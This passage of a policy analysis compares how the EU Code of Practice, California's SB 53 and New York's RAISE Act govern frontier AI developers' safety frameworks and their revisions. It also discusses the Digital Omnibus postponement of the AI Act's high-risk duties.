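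### Europe's rule: choose the criteria first

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls on each signatory to describe and justify its own criteria for accepting a risk, including a series of risk tiers. The signatory also has to outline the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached.

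Before releasing a model, the signatory identifies its systemic risks, analyses them and compares them with the criteria. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and starts the assessment again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical for developers to define the tiers in advance, because this stops them from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release.

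That is an improvement on deciding case by case. The duty to outline safeguards in advance also addresses the problem OpenAI faced in August 2026, when it had a Critical model and no published standard for protecting it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes three tiers for cyberattacks and three for biological and chemical weapons, but does not say which safeguards each tier requires. This is only the public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the Code, so the full version may contain more.

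But a developer that chooses its own criteria can also change them. The Code's main protection against lower standards is its requirement that frameworks be at least "state-of-the-art". Since a handful of companies largely determine the state of the art, the requirement could raise a careless developer's standards to those of its rivals, but it would offer less protection if they all loosened their criteria together.

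### What developers owe when they revise a framework

The Code and the two state laws require developers to explain their revisions.

| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may no longer be adequate | At least once a year |
| After a change | A changelog saying how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date | The modified framework and a justification, for material changes |
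| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office, with nothing redacted | The public, with redactions allowed for reasons such as trade secrets and security |
| Deadline | Five business days after the developer confirms the change | 30 days |

European regulators get more information than the American states do, and get it sooner. A signatory's review must record any time the signatory failed to follow its own framework, and why. In the American states, a developer could adopt a looser rule, release a model under it and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change, though it would still have to summarise its risk assessment by the time of release.

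Neither approach requires the full list of changes that Zhu proposed. By Zhu's count, readers could not fully identify 60 per cent of the material changes in three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and 67 per cent in five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to rule out an effect, but there is no sign yet that the law has helped. The AI Office could compile the list of changes itself, because signatories send it every version.

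The states also made it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. This gives a published promise legal force, but only if the promise appears in the document that the developer designates as its framework. OpenAI's designated framework under California law is the Frontier Governance Framework. It does not repeat the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development of a Critical model, and provides only that OpenAI may approve a model for further development when the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator would therefore probably struggle to enforce the halt, which was OpenAI's strictest rule.

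### The AI Act's postponed duties

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions and policing. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as software for sorting job applications | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
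| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The delay had much to do with late standards. European standards bodies were writing harmonised standards to turn the Act's general duties into technical requirements, and regulators presume that a company which follows them complies with the law. When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, according to FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists the wider aims as simplifying the rules, reducing the burden on companies and addressing acknowledged implementation problems.

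There is a strong case for calling this delay orderly. The Commission proposed it more than eight months before the first deadline, and Parliament and the Council negotiated it in public. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the new timetable as fixed, so another delay in the standards will not automatically postpone the duties again. The Omnibus also added prohibited practices, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, so it did not only loosen the Act.

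The reason for postponing the duties was not that high-risk systems had turned out to be safer. Companies could have begun with the general duties before the standards were ready, because the Act treated the standards as a way to show compliance and did not require them. The final text took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* called this "the very last minute". Companies that had prepared on time had paid for work that their slower competitors could now put off.

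The delay may also have effects after it ends. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus clarified the Act's grace period for systems already on the market when the duties begin. A later start date gives companies time to bring more systems to market and qualify for the grace period.

The EU's decision to delay the rules is a temporary case of threshold drift, because it suspends the consequences of falling short for up to 16 months without new evidence about the danger. This is much milder than removing a duty, and will remain so if the EU keeps to the new dates. Companies can keep selling the systems during the delay, whereas in 1974, when biologists did not yet have safety rules for recombinant DNA, they delayed the experiments.

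### A floor under the promises, or a copy of them

Supporters argue that these laws turn voluntary promises into a minimum that no large developer can abandon. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly, told IAPP that companies had not always kept their commitments, and that the bill held them "to even less than what they promised but establishing some baselines". He was defending the June version of the bill, from before legislators gave up the ban and most of the fines.

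There is already some evidence that the law sets a minimum standard. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its Frontier Governance Framework covers "harmful manipulation" because the law requires it to address a broader set of risks. A developer that published nothing about its safety testing, as xAI did when it released Grok 4, would now risk a fine in California. Regulators can enforce the ban on false statements about compliance even when a framework is vague, although the ban exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

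The evidence that legislators copied existing practice is stronger for the limits themselves. In both states, they wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice, then required much the same kind of framework. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose.

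The legal definition of severe harm had little effect on OpenAI's thresholds. The Frontier Governance Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills more than 50 people, while the Preparedness Framework puts the figure in the thousands. Yet the newer framework's upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the older one's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. If those thresholds were right for a disaster that kills thousands, one would expect at least some to be lower for a disaster that kills 51. For manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and lists no thresholds.

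METR (2025) published a template to help developers write a framework under the new rules, based mainly on the EU Code and to a lesser extent on SB 53 and existing company policies. It warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". This suggests that a developer could do much of what the law requires without making its models safe enough, although a template with blanks cannot show how far a conscientious company would reduce the risks when filling it in.

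Making frameworks binding could encourage developers to write weaker ones. A company that promises to keep a model's failure rate below 5 per cent can be fined for missing that figure, but it is much harder to prove that a company has broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable". xAI dropped its two numerical limits in June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. It gave no reason, so the law may have played no part, but every developer the law covers has this incentive.

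The laws therefore set a minimum for what developers must disclose, but leave the accepted level of risk largely as the companies had set it. Disclosure is still useful because critics can object to a weak limit only if they can read it.

New York has a clearer route than California to a stricter rule. Its new office within the Department of Financial Services can write regulations, and from January 2028 it will publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the law. California's Department of Technology must also make yearly recommendations, starting by January 2027, but they concern which models and developers the law covers, not how it defines catastrophic risk.
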